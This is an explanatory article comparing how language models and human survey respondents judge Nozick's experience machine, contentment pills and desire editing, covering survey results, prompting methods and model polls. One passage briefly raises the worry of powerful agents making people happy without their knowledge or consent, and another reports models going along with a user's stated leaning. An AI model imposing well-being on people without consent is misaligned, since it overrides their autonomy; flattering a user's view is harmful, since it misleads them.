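# How language models judge experience machines and forced happiness, compared with human surveys

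## The scenarios and the ways to put them to a language model

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experiences he or she wants. Robert Nozick (1974) used it in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. Most philosophers have read it as an objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. In surveys since then, most respondents have refused the offer in its classic form. Language models are now asked the same question, along with the harder one of whether anyone may make other people happy without their consent. Their answers depend heavily on the scenario and on exactly what the prompt asks for.

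### Nozick's machine

In Nozick's 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank. The person has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and believes it is really happening. People choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Nozick also removes some practical reasons to refuse. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and he tells readers to ignore the question of who services the machines.

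The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* loosely describes Nozick's scenario as an offer of two years. Nozick asks about plugging in "for life", and two years is the length of each programme. In a survey reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), some of the students who refused the machine complained that coming out every two years would be depressing.

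Nozick's 1989 version, from *The Examined Life*, has no compulsory breaks. The choice covers the rest of one's life, and the person forgets having made it. A random device can add uncertainty for those who want it. The machines come from friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy, which should reduce worries about the operators. Nozick asks whether a whole life inside would be the very best life, or tie for best. He does not ask whether it would be better than a life of torture, or whether an afternoon in the machine would do any harm, and he allows that it might be fine in limited doses.

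Nozick's 1974 text gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, and they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. Second, people want to be a certain sort of person, but Nozick thinks there is no fact about whether someone long in the tank is brave, kind or witty. He calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its user to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. To test these reasons, he adds a transformation machine, which turns people into whoever they would like to be, and a result machine, which produces whatever effects they would have had on the world. He still finds something missing, and suggests that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. By 1989 he bases most of his argument on that contact. He thinks putting everyone in the same tank, with one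 coordinated illusion, would make the machine less objectionable but still not acceptable.

### Contentment drugs and edited desires

A drug that produces contentment only partly resembles the experience machine, though Nozick remarked that some people regard psychoactive drugs as "mere local experience machines". Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an "experience pill" in a survey, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a pill changes how people feel without changing their perception of the world. Whoever takes it keeps their real friends and real job, but their feelings no longer fit their circumstances. A person can therefore refuse the machine and accept the pill without contradiction. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky discusses a pill closer to the machine, which simulates the joy of scientific discovery. He would refuse it because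 the joy would come without a discovery.

Desire editing changes what people want until they are satisfied with what they have. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, collects the standard cases. Christoph Fehige imagines someone painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish for that. Kate now has what she wants, but it is hard to see how this benefits her. Connie Rosati makes a related objection to hypnosis and brain surgery, which can make a person care about almost anything. She argues that the resulting good does not suit the person, because somebody has altered the person to fit it.

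Each of these can be chosen or imposed. Nozick describes an offer, set up so that only the chooser's own life is at stake. Forced bliss means making people happy by machine, drug or brain change without their free and informed consent, so it also raises the question of what one person may do to another. Someone who would gladly plug in can still find it outrageous to connect a sleeping neighbour. Yudkowsky has this kind of case in mind when he worries about agents powerful enough to improve people's futures without their knowledge.

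### What the theories of well-being imply

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard definitions. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If the machine or the drug delivers more net pleasure than ordinary life, using it is better for the person. Desire editing helps only to the extent that it makes the person feel better. Some hedonists resist the conclusion about the machine. Fred Feldman, for example, has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true can count for more than the same pleasure taken in something false.

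Desire-satisfaction theories hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Someone who wants to write a novel but only seems to write one in the machine hasn't got what they wanted, so plugging in would leave most people's central desires unfulfilled. But a few people want only pleasant experiences, and the theory implies that they should plug in. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, counts this against desire theories because even those people seem to be missing something.

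Desire editing splits this family in two. If well-being is the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, then adding satisfied desires raises it, and Kate's pill benefits her. Dietz calls this the proactive view. On the rival, reactive view, only the satisfaction of desires that a person already has can be a benefit. The reactive view fits most people's reaction to Kate, but Dietz shows that it is hard to formulate without problems. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Giving her the book then seems to benefit her, which makes it hard to explain why creating the desire and satisfying it could not.

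According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A person in the tank has little of either. But pleasure may also be on the list, so the verdict depends on how much weight each item gets, and life in the machine could still be better than a sufficiently miserable life outside.

None of these theories settles what people may impose on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold very demanding views about which lives are good and still forbid all paternalistic interference. So a hedonist about well-being need not approve of forced bliss. Moving from "this would be better for her" to "do it to her" requires a moral theory, such as hedonistic utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

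### Would you, should you, and is it better for you?

A convinced hedonist with two small children might say that she would not plug into the experience machine, because electrodes terrify her, and that she should not, because her children need her. She could still believe, without contradicting herself, that the machine would be better for her.

Surveys and prompts often fail to separate whether someone would plug in from whether plugging in would be best for them. Nozick asks "Would you plug in?", but Bramble argues that he uses the choice only to prompt an intuition about whether plugging in would be best for the person. On this reading, Nozick's argument is that hedonism entails that plugging in would be best for a person, but it would not be, so hedonism is false. A refusal that comes from fear of a breakdown or duty to a spouse has no bearing on whether plugging in would be best for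 the person. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Researchers have taken such answers as a sign of bias, and some may be, but a respondent can sensibly give both if they read "would you?" as a question about personal taste and "should he?" as one about the stranger's interests.

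In *How To Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2016) proposes asking people to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside and judge which is better for the person who lives it, instead of asking them to choose. This removes the influence of fear of malfunction and preference for the familiar. Bramble thinks it also weakens the objection, because it is less obvious that two such lives differ in well-being than that it would be bad for someone halfway through a real life to plug in.

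"Would you?" is the oddest of the three questions to ask a language model, because a model has no body to put in a tank and no ordinary life to leave. Its answer may describe what the assistant recommends, what a typical person would do, or what an imagined human narrator would choose, and the wording does not specify which.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network that generates text in response to text (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). It learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" (example from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026). Further training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into an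 assistant by shifting those probabilities so that the model answers questions, keeps a certain tone and declines some requests.

At each step the software draws one continuation from the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable ones. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "accept" 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and as the temperature approaches zero the model practically always refuses. A finding that a model "always" refuses may therefore reflect the temperature as much as the model. Small samples can also mislead, because at 70%, three draws in a row will all be refusals about a third of the time. Even in a larger sample, 70 refusals in 100 draws from one model measure how that model's probabilities are spread, while 70 refusals among 100 people measure how much those people disagree.

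Researchers usually deal with this by repeating the question. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. To determine each model's position, they forced it to choose six times per question at temperature 1.0 and varied the order of the options. The six answers split evenly for only 13 of the 1,320 pairs of model and question.

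Forcing a choice also creates problems. A prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) ends with "Which of the following would you do? Respond solely with A or B", and its instructions rule out any reply that begins "I cannot". This yields clean data but prevents the model from saying that the question is unclear. Models also favour particular option labels regardless of content. Some researchers skip the written reply and read the probability of the first word directly. However, Wang and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), found that the most probable first word often differs from the answer the model then writes. *GYROval* (2026) cites conflicting findings about which way forced choice shifts the results.

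How a question is asked can have a large effect on a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and changed only the format of the question. The verdict stayed the same across all three formats in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that gap is probably noise, because the replies in one format were free-form and another model had to sort them into five categories. Two human coders doing the same job agreed on only 66.1% of them. But the two structured formats needed no such sorting, and their verdicts still matched only 67.6% of the time. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

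### Four requests that look alike

A prompt for the model's own verdict might read, "Is a life in the experience machine better for the person than a real one? Answer yes or no." The reply is the model's stated position under that format, and researchers can compare it with the majority view in a survey that used the same question.

Asking a model for advice gives it a different task. A user might write, "I've been offered a permanent place in an experience machine and I'm inclined to take it. What should I do?" The user has stated a leaning, and models differ in how far they go along with it. On public policy questions, Pradhan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies, but under forced choice Muse took a strong position on 73%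 of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. All the models pressed their own view harder on moral dilemmas than on policy. Human surveys have no exact counterpart to this request. The nearest is Weijers's version about a friend, in which respondents learn that they would never actually tell the friend what to do.

A prediction question, such as "What percentage of American adults would accept a permanent place in an experience machine?", has a right answer, at least in principle. A model could correctly predict 20% even if its own verdict was to accept. Researchers also ask models to predict the answers of one described person at a time. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) told models to act as a political scientist predicting how a given voter would respond, and compared eight methods of extracting the answer. Restricting the model to the valid options worked best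 overall. But the paper scored each method by how well its answers matched those of real voters, so the result doesn't show which method best elicits a model's own view.

The remaining method is to assign the model a role, as in "You are a 54-year-old nurse with two grown children. Would you enter the machine?" The model replies in the first person, so the reply is easy to mistake for its own verdict. Pradhan and colleagues tested something similar by asking each model to argue for an assigned side. All six models argued either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the position they had taken under forced choice. In 99% of those replies, the model presented the assigned view as its own.

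## What surveys of people found

Between 10% and 87% of survey respondents have preferred the experience machine to real life, depending on the wording and the sample, so researchers who want to compare a model's answers with people's must first choose which survey to use. Philosophers disagree about what explains this range. People may refuse the machine because they value contact with reality, as Nozick thought, or because they dislike change, doubt that the machine would work or don't want to lose their families.

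### The classic offer

On 15 August 2012 Dan Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, handed out questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student responded to one of seven scenarios. Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that 66 (84%) of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario chose reality. The marketing and philosophy students did not differ significantly.

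Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a much shorter description of the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% of their participants chose reality and 29% chose the machine.

Professional philosophers answered much as Weijers's students did. The PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020 invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. On the experience machine, 1,262 respondents (76.9%) accepted or leaned towards "no", 219 (13.3%) towards "yes", and 160 (9.7%) gave another answer. Among those who said yes or no, 85% refused. The question read only "Experience machine (would you enter?)", with no scenario, so respondents had to rely on whatever version they remembered. Many had presumably learned the case as a refutation of hedonism, which makes their answers less independent of Nozick than the students' were.

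Refusal was much less common in a later online survey. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered a permanent place in a machine to 140 American online workers with at least a high school education. He told them to ignore the effects on family and society, assume that the machines always work, and say what would be best for themselves. Of these respondents, 42% thought they should accept. Weijers calls this "basically a clean version of Nozick's original", but the offer is more generous than Nozick's. Respondents read that they had tried the machine before, that it was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, and that it had spared them all health problems and disabilities. The sample, the offer and the question all differ from the student survey, so the gap between 16% and 42% can't be attributed to any one of them.

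### Learning that you are already plugged in

If people refuse the machine because they want contact with reality, they should also want to leave it if they learn they are already inside. Adam Kolber proposed this reversal in 1994, and De Brigard tested it in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In his story, which Ross quotes at length in *A Response to The Experience Machine* (2022), a stranger comes to the reader's door on a Saturday morning. The stranger explains that neurophysiologists plugged the reader's brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program has produced everything the reader has experienced so far. The reader can go back to real life, or stay connected and forget the conversation.

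De Brigard wrote three versions of the story and gave each to 24 students, whom The Chronicle of Higher Education describes as undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. When the story gave no details of their real life, 54% chose to return to real life. That fell to 13% when real life meant a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and was 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

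The 13% is the most quoted of these results, and writers often present it as the outcome of the whole study. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, says that the share choosing reality "dropped significantly to 13%" when people imagined they were already plugged in. That figure is three of 24 students, all of whom were choosing between a pleasant illusion and prison. Nozick had explicitly set aside comparisons with a dreadful alternative. The neutral version is a fairer comparison with his offer, and a small majority in that version chose to leave the machine.

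The Monaco result is harder to reconcile with Nozick's view. Half the students chose to stay in the machine, even though leaving would have given them wealth and success as well as truth. De Brigard then reran the neutral version with a warning that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and this time 59% chose to stay.

De Brigard concludes that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call such a preference status quo bias when it is inappropriate. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives two everyday examples. In the first, experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted a free swap, though chance alone should have left far more of them with the gift they liked less. The second is a study of electricity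 customers, some with reliable, expensive power and others with cheaper, less reliable power. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability that the researchers labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

Reversing the story is a standard way to detect status quo bias, but it doesn't remove it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's students had a new reason to favour the machine, since it was now their status quo. Familiarity also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, people should keep a simulated life about as often as a real one, yet 84% of Weijers's students kept their real life, while only 46% of De Brigard's students kept the simulated one in the neutral version. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed and De Brigard's had only 24 respondents.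 In a group that small, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to reduce the bias by making both options equally familiar. His students read about Boris, a stranger who has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else and assuming the machine works perfectly.

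In this version, 54.5% favoured the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82, but a footnote in Weijers's paper gives 77, and only 77 fits the percentage (42 of 77 students). A majority that small could easily arise by chance if the population were evenly split. The result still shows a large shift from the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer.

Several changes together produced the shift. In his 2018 slides, Weijers estimates that removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story, while still asking about the respondent's own life, moved answers by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger moved them another 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality added 12 more. On these estimates, the split life, which was designed to neutralise the status quo, accounts for less than a third of the total, although asking about a stranger probably also weakens attachment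 to one's own life.

An earlier round in 2011, with philosophy and business students, gave similar results. Among students who read about Boris's divided life, 75 of 124 (60%) favoured the machine. When Boris was simply a stranger with an offer, 45 of 93 (48%) did. In the 2011 text, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". Weijers changed this in 2012 so that they only felt as if they did. Support for the machine was about 6 points lower after the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

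Boris's case is also limited in what it can show because his life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland argues that someone can value contact with reality and still think that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. He thinks De Brigard's results support this, since 87% chose the machine when the alternative was prison, but only 50% did when it was Monaco.

### Family and friends

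Basil Smith (2011) criticised De Brigard's experiments for their small groups, their all-student sample and the lack of detail about procedure. His main complaint was that the reversed story changes what people stand to lose. Someone who leaves the machine gives up every relationship they have, so a preference for staying may reflect attachment to particular people rather than a general bias towards the familiar.

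Smith ran his own version on a more varied sample, drawn from two countries and several settings and demographic groups. His neutral story stressed that returning to reality meant starting life anew, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. Weijers compares this with the 59% who chose to stay in De Brigard's second neutral version. He attributes most of the difference to the extra emphasis on starting again, and takes the broad agreement as some evidence that students are not badly unrepresentative. Smith also tested a version in which the people in the respondent's life would be recreated outside the machine, so that returning to reality would not mean losing them. Weijers accepts that Smith's experiments show that losing relationships may make status quo bias look considerably stronger than it is, but he thinks a non-negligible part of the bias remains.

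One of Weijers's earlier thought experiments has the problem Smith describes. In his "Trip to Reality", a philosopher at a conference leaves an experience machine and finds that nearly all of their friends and family are in machines too or do not exist. Weijers says far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, but a wish to avoid loneliness could explain the difference just as well as habit could.

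In 2018 Weijers tested the effect of relationships directly. He took the version that 42% of online workers had accepted and added that all the respondent's family, friends and dependants had already moved into machines of their own. The respondent could no longer contact them anywhere, but the respondent's machine would supply enhanced copies of them. Of the 101 people who read this version, 68% thought they should accept.

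The 26-point increase is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that many people who choose reality do so because of the people in it. But besides removing a reason to stay, the addition makes ordinary life lonelier and therefore less pleasant, which would matter to a hedonist too. It also implies that everyone respondents trust has judged the machine worth entering.

Attachment to other people does not clearly support Nozick's view in De Brigard's story, because the friends a student would lose by leaving are simulated. A student who stays for their sake prefers a familiar simulation of friendship to the chance of real friends. In Nozick's original offer, the friends are real, so wanting to stay with them is one way of wanting contact with reality.

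Weijers also looked for personal traits that predicted the choice. In the first online survey, people were more likely to choose to plug in if they were more interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed more often, or scored higher on a measure of closed-mindedness. He tested many traits without correcting for their number, and called this "fishing". In the second survey, neither depression nor interest in virtual reality predicted the choice.

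### Disbelieving the story

Respondents may also reject something the scenario stipulates, such as the machine's reliability. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found it in 34% of the students who turned down Nozick's offer. He attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, meaning that the students added unpleasant features the scenario does not contain.

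Those figures change the overall result less than one might expect. Discarding 34% of the 66 refusals leaves about 44, against 13 acceptances, so 77% still choose reality. Also discarding the students who imagined too much lowers that share to about 74%. This probably overcorrects, because it removes doubtful refusals but keeps every acceptance. The coding is also open to dispute. Weijers counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as imagining too much, but according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it.

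Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people accept the stipulations. Löhr gave several versions of the case to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that he classed as some kind of imaginative failure. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question concerned only the respondent's own good. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Löhr could judge only whether the reasons people wrote down were relevant, not how vividly or accurately they imagined the machine. Still, his results give little support for trusting philosophers' answers and disregarding everyone else's.

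The students' written reasons are uncertain evidence. Weijers allows that some students may have decided by gut feeling and invented a justification afterwards. For example, a student who blamed a possible malfunction might also have refused a machine that was guaranteed to work.

### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the machine with an experience pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because people are used to taking pills and because the pill leaves them in touch with the world.

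If people care about contact with reality, they should object less to a pill that preserves it, so the result fits Nozick's view. It fits status quo bias equally well, because the pill disrupts a person's present life less than the machine does. The two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Comparisons with language models should therefore use 53% as a baseline for questions about pills, but not for questions about machines.

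### Two equally happy lives

Rowland tried to isolate the value of reality by removing the difference in pleasure. He gave 81 online workers a revised story about Boris, in which a real life and a life in the machine would be equally long and happy, the machine would never malfunction, and Boris had enjoyed himself equally in both settings. Neither option let Boris carry on as before. When asked what was best for Boris himself, 73 of the 81 respondents (90%) chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

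The questionnaire didn't let respondents answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer hedonism implies. According to the encyclopedia, this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that indifferent respondents should have split roughly evenly between the options, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most of them wrote that reality matters in itself. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that most respondents favoured reality, but probably fewer than 90% would have chosen it if they could also have answered "equal".

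Another objection, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem, would apply even if the missing box were added. Suppose a respondent is 95% confident that only experiences matter. If two lives feel the same and one is also real, the sensible choice is the real one, because the respondent loses nothing by choosing it and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something. A near-certain hedonist would therefore give the same answer as someone who cares deeply about truth. Buscicchi (2021) rejects the equal-lives argument on this ground in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. The objection also applies to Lin's comparison of two lives that feel identical.

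Weijers and Nicholls have a point about the choice, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Rowland's respondents' answers. Someone hedging against a small chance of error would be unlikely to explain their choice by saying that reality matters in itself. Weijers and Nicholls propose having respondents rate two lives separately from 1 to 10, one very happy and spent in a machine, the other real but only slightly happy. This would help settle the question, because people could give equal ratings, and preferring the real life would mean accepting less happiness.

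### What the answers imply about hedonism

Philosophers who use the experience machine to argue against hedonism usually reason from what people prefer to what is good for them. In the version that Weijers and Nicholls consider strongest, the premise is that most reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The argument is that this preference is best explained by people valuing reality for its own sake, and that their valuing it this way is best explained by reality being good for people for its own sake, which would make hedonism false.

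The surveys cast doubt on the first two steps. The majority for reality shrinks or disappears under some wordings, and bias or attachment to other people explains at least part of it. Weijers concludes that his Boris case is not strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences count. De Brigard goes further than Weijers. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion to the factors that may make people refuse the machine, and he points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

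Some hedonists also suggest that people refuse the machine because the thought of entering it distresses them. Refusing would then be a way to avoid displeasure, like putting off a visit to the dentist. The encyclopedia considers a modest version of this explanation plausible, but nobody has shown that such distress accounts for a large share of the refusals.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, treats the answers as judgments about trade-offs. A respondent may value both pleasure and reality and choose whichever option seems better overall, so he rejects the assumption, made in much of the dispute, that a vote for the machine is a vote for hedonism. His view fits the data well. Support for the machine is 87% when the alternative is prison and 50% when it is Monaco, and it is 10% in Rowland's survey, where the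 machine offers no extra pleasure. If people cared only about experiences, Rowland's respondents would have had no reason to reject the machine so heavily, apart from the hedging that Weijers and Nicholls describe. The surveys therefore give some support to the view that many people value reality, but much weaker support to the view that they value it above a large gain in happiness.

### Samples, hypothetical choices and the human baseline

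Most of these figures come from small groups of students or online workers, mainly in English-speaking countries, so they cannot show what older people, people in other cultures or humanity as a whole would choose. The encyclopedia dismisses this complaint, arguing that the experiments aim to test an argument and only need to show that answers change when irrelevant details do. But the choice of sample matters when the surveys are used as a human baseline, because a model that accepts the machine 40% of the time might look unusual beside Weijers's students and typical beside his online workers.

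The choices are also imaginary, and Smith argued that survey respondents cannot fully adopt the state of mind of someone facing such an important decision. *Ethical Perspectives* published a reply, *We can test the experience machine* (2012), and a response from Smith. The encyclopedia's answer is that people without a real machine in front of them may judge more calmly and therefore better. That is a fair defence of the surveys as evidence about value, but it implies that they do not predict how many people would really plug in.

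De Brigard's and Weijers's experiments gave respondents only two options. Stevenson criticises this because people could not say that they were unsure or that the choice was close. In all of the machine scenarios, either the respondent or Boris decides, so the results do not show whether people would accept a machine forced on someone else.

The table shows the share of respondents who preferred the machine or pill in each version. Respondents said what they would choose in rows marked "own choice" and what was best for themselves in rows marked "own good". Both the samples and the wording differ between rows, so a gap between two rows may not be a framing effect.

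| Survey | Scenario | Question | Respondents | Machine or pill | Reality or no pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2012 | Nozick's 1974 offer | Own choice | 79 students | 16% | 84% |
| PhilPapers, 2020 | No scenario, "would you enter?" | Own choice | 1,641 philosophers | 13% | 77% (other: 10%) |
| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Short description of the machine | Own choice | Survey participants | 29% | 71% |
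| Hindriks and Douven, 2018 | Experience pill | Own choice | Survey participants | 53% | 47% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Permanent place, much more enjoyable life | Own good | 140 US online workers | 42% | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Same, with family and friends already in machines | Own good | 101 US online workers | 68% | 32% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already plugged in, real life not described | Own choice | 24 students | 46% | 54% |
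| De Brigard, 2010 | Already plugged in, real life in prison | Own choice | 24 students | 87% | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already plugged in, real life as a rich artist | Own choice | 24 students | 50% | 50% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already plugged in, real life very different | Own choice | Students | 59% | 41% |
| Smith, 2011 | Already plugged in, must start anew outside | Own choice | Mixed sample, two countries | 71% | 29% |
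| Weijers, 2011 | Stranger receives an offer | Stranger's choice | 93 students | 48% | 52% |
| Weijers, 2011 | Stranger has spent half his life in the machine | Stranger's choice | 124 students | 60% | 40% |
| Weijers, 2012 | Same, but autonomy in the machine is only apparent | Stranger's good | 77 students | 55% | 45% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Stranger, two equally happy lives | Stranger's good | 81 online workers | 10% | 90% |

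## Direct polls of models on plugging in

In two informal polls, eleven language models answered a question about entering the experience machine, and all eleven refused. Most people refuse the classic offer too. The polls can't establish that models refuse more often than people do, because each model answered only once, to one wording of the question, and the answers are probably not independent.

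### Five models and the PhilPapers questions

In January 2025 a user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, posted *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*. The user gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 forty questions from the PhilPapers Survey with the same prompt: "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" All five models answered "no" to the experience machine question and gave a one-line reason.

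The phrase "if you had opinions" probably helped get answers from models that would otherwise have said they have no views, but it also makes it unclear whose view each answer expresses. GPT-4o wrote that a simulated life "would deprive me of genuine experiences and personal growth", a reason that makes sense from a human but not from software with no life outside the machine. Grok-2 wrote that real experiences and relationships "are valued over simulated pleasures", without saying who values them. That reads more like a report of common opinion, as does its reason for not pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others ("Ethical intuition often opposes" it).

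The models' reasons also address different questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reason was that authentic experiences and genuine relationships have value beyond subjective experience. Gemini 1.5's was that real experiences, even bad ones, seem essential to a meaningful life. A person could agree with that and still think that the machine would give its user greater well-being. The PhilPapers question, "would you enter?", permits either reading, and it gave neither the philosophers nor the models a scenario.

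### Six models in an Opper debate

Opper, an AI company, publishes AI Roundtables, in which several models vote on a question and explain their votes. Its 2026 roundtable *Should you plug into the Experience Machine?* polled GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. All six voted "no".

The prompt follows Nozick's 1974 description closely, down to the examples of writing a great book and making friends. Its question is more precise than Nozick's. Models must judge whether plugging in for the rest of one's life is the right choice "to maximize your own well-being", which excludes duties to other people and leaves much less room for personal taste. But the prompt omits Nozick's assurances that the machine is reliable and that other people may plug in too, as well as his 1989 assurance that the operators are friendly and trustworthy.

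Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about "human well-being", and Kimi K2.6 about "the person whose life is supposedly going well". Both were judging what would be good for a human being, and none of the six models described itself as having a physical life that it wanted to keep. The replies therefore don't support the claim in Opper's summary that it is ironic for a panel of "purely digital entities" to vote to remain in physical reality.

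Opper reports that the six agreed "after discussion". Another Opper debate, *If you stopped comparing yourselves to humans*, suggests how such a discussion works. Four models voted on whether they have any kind of awareness, and Grok 4.3 explained why it was keeping its vote by assessing the arguments of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 by name, so the models had read one another's reasoning before they wrote their published replies. That debate ended 3–1, so the format does not force agreement. In the experience machine debate, none of the published replies mentions another model, and Opper doesn't say whether any model changed its vote.

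Two other roundtables suggest that a unanimous vote may reveal little about models' general attitudes. In Opper's *if you had the chance to stop being a large language model*, all four models declined the chance to become a real human. Claude Opus 4.7 said that the change would end the thing it is rather than improve it. In Opper's *You gain full intelligence*, all six models chose a human body with an average human lifespan over living inside a computer until human civilisation collapses. The two votes do not strictly contradict each other, because the line-ups differed and the second question added that the models would "feel everything". Still, someone who had read only one of them would probably have predicted the other wrongly. In the second roundtable the models had again read each other's answers, and Kimi K2.5 noted their "remarkable convergence".

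### How closely the reasons follow Nozick's

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the first two of Nozick's three 1974 reasons in the same order and in nearly the same words. It wrote that people care about "actually *doing* things" and "desire to be a certain kind of person", which someone floating in a tank cannot become. The other five Opper replies all mention real achievement or activity, as well as contact with reality in some form. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 named Nozick, although the prompt named only his machine. Some of the resemblance comes from the prompt, which borrows his examples, and some may come from discussions of his argument in the training data.

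The replies differ from Nozick's argument mainly in how much they discuss relationships. Eight of the eleven models mentioned them, including all six in the Opper debate. Nozick gives making a friend as an example of what the machine can simulate, but he doesn't list relationships as a separate reason not to plug in.

Human respondents also care about relationships, but they often worry about losing the family and friends they already have. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 68% accepted the machine in a scenario where their families had already moved into machines of their own. The models objected that simulated friends are not friends. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that relationships in the machine "would not be mutual", and Gemini 3.5 Flash called loving a simulated projection "a profound form of loneliness". This objection applies even when the family has moved, so a consistent model would also refuse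 the version that most of Weijers's respondents accepted.

None of the eleven models mentioned a possible malfunction, a fear of the procedure or a duty to someone outside. Human respondents often mention these. In Weijers's 2012 survey, about a third of the students who turned down Nozick's offer rejected something the scenario stipulates. The models' reasons are therefore more relevant to the philosophical question than many of the students' were. But those reasons are weak evidence of what produced the refusals, because a model can write a good justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Weijers had the same doubt about his students.

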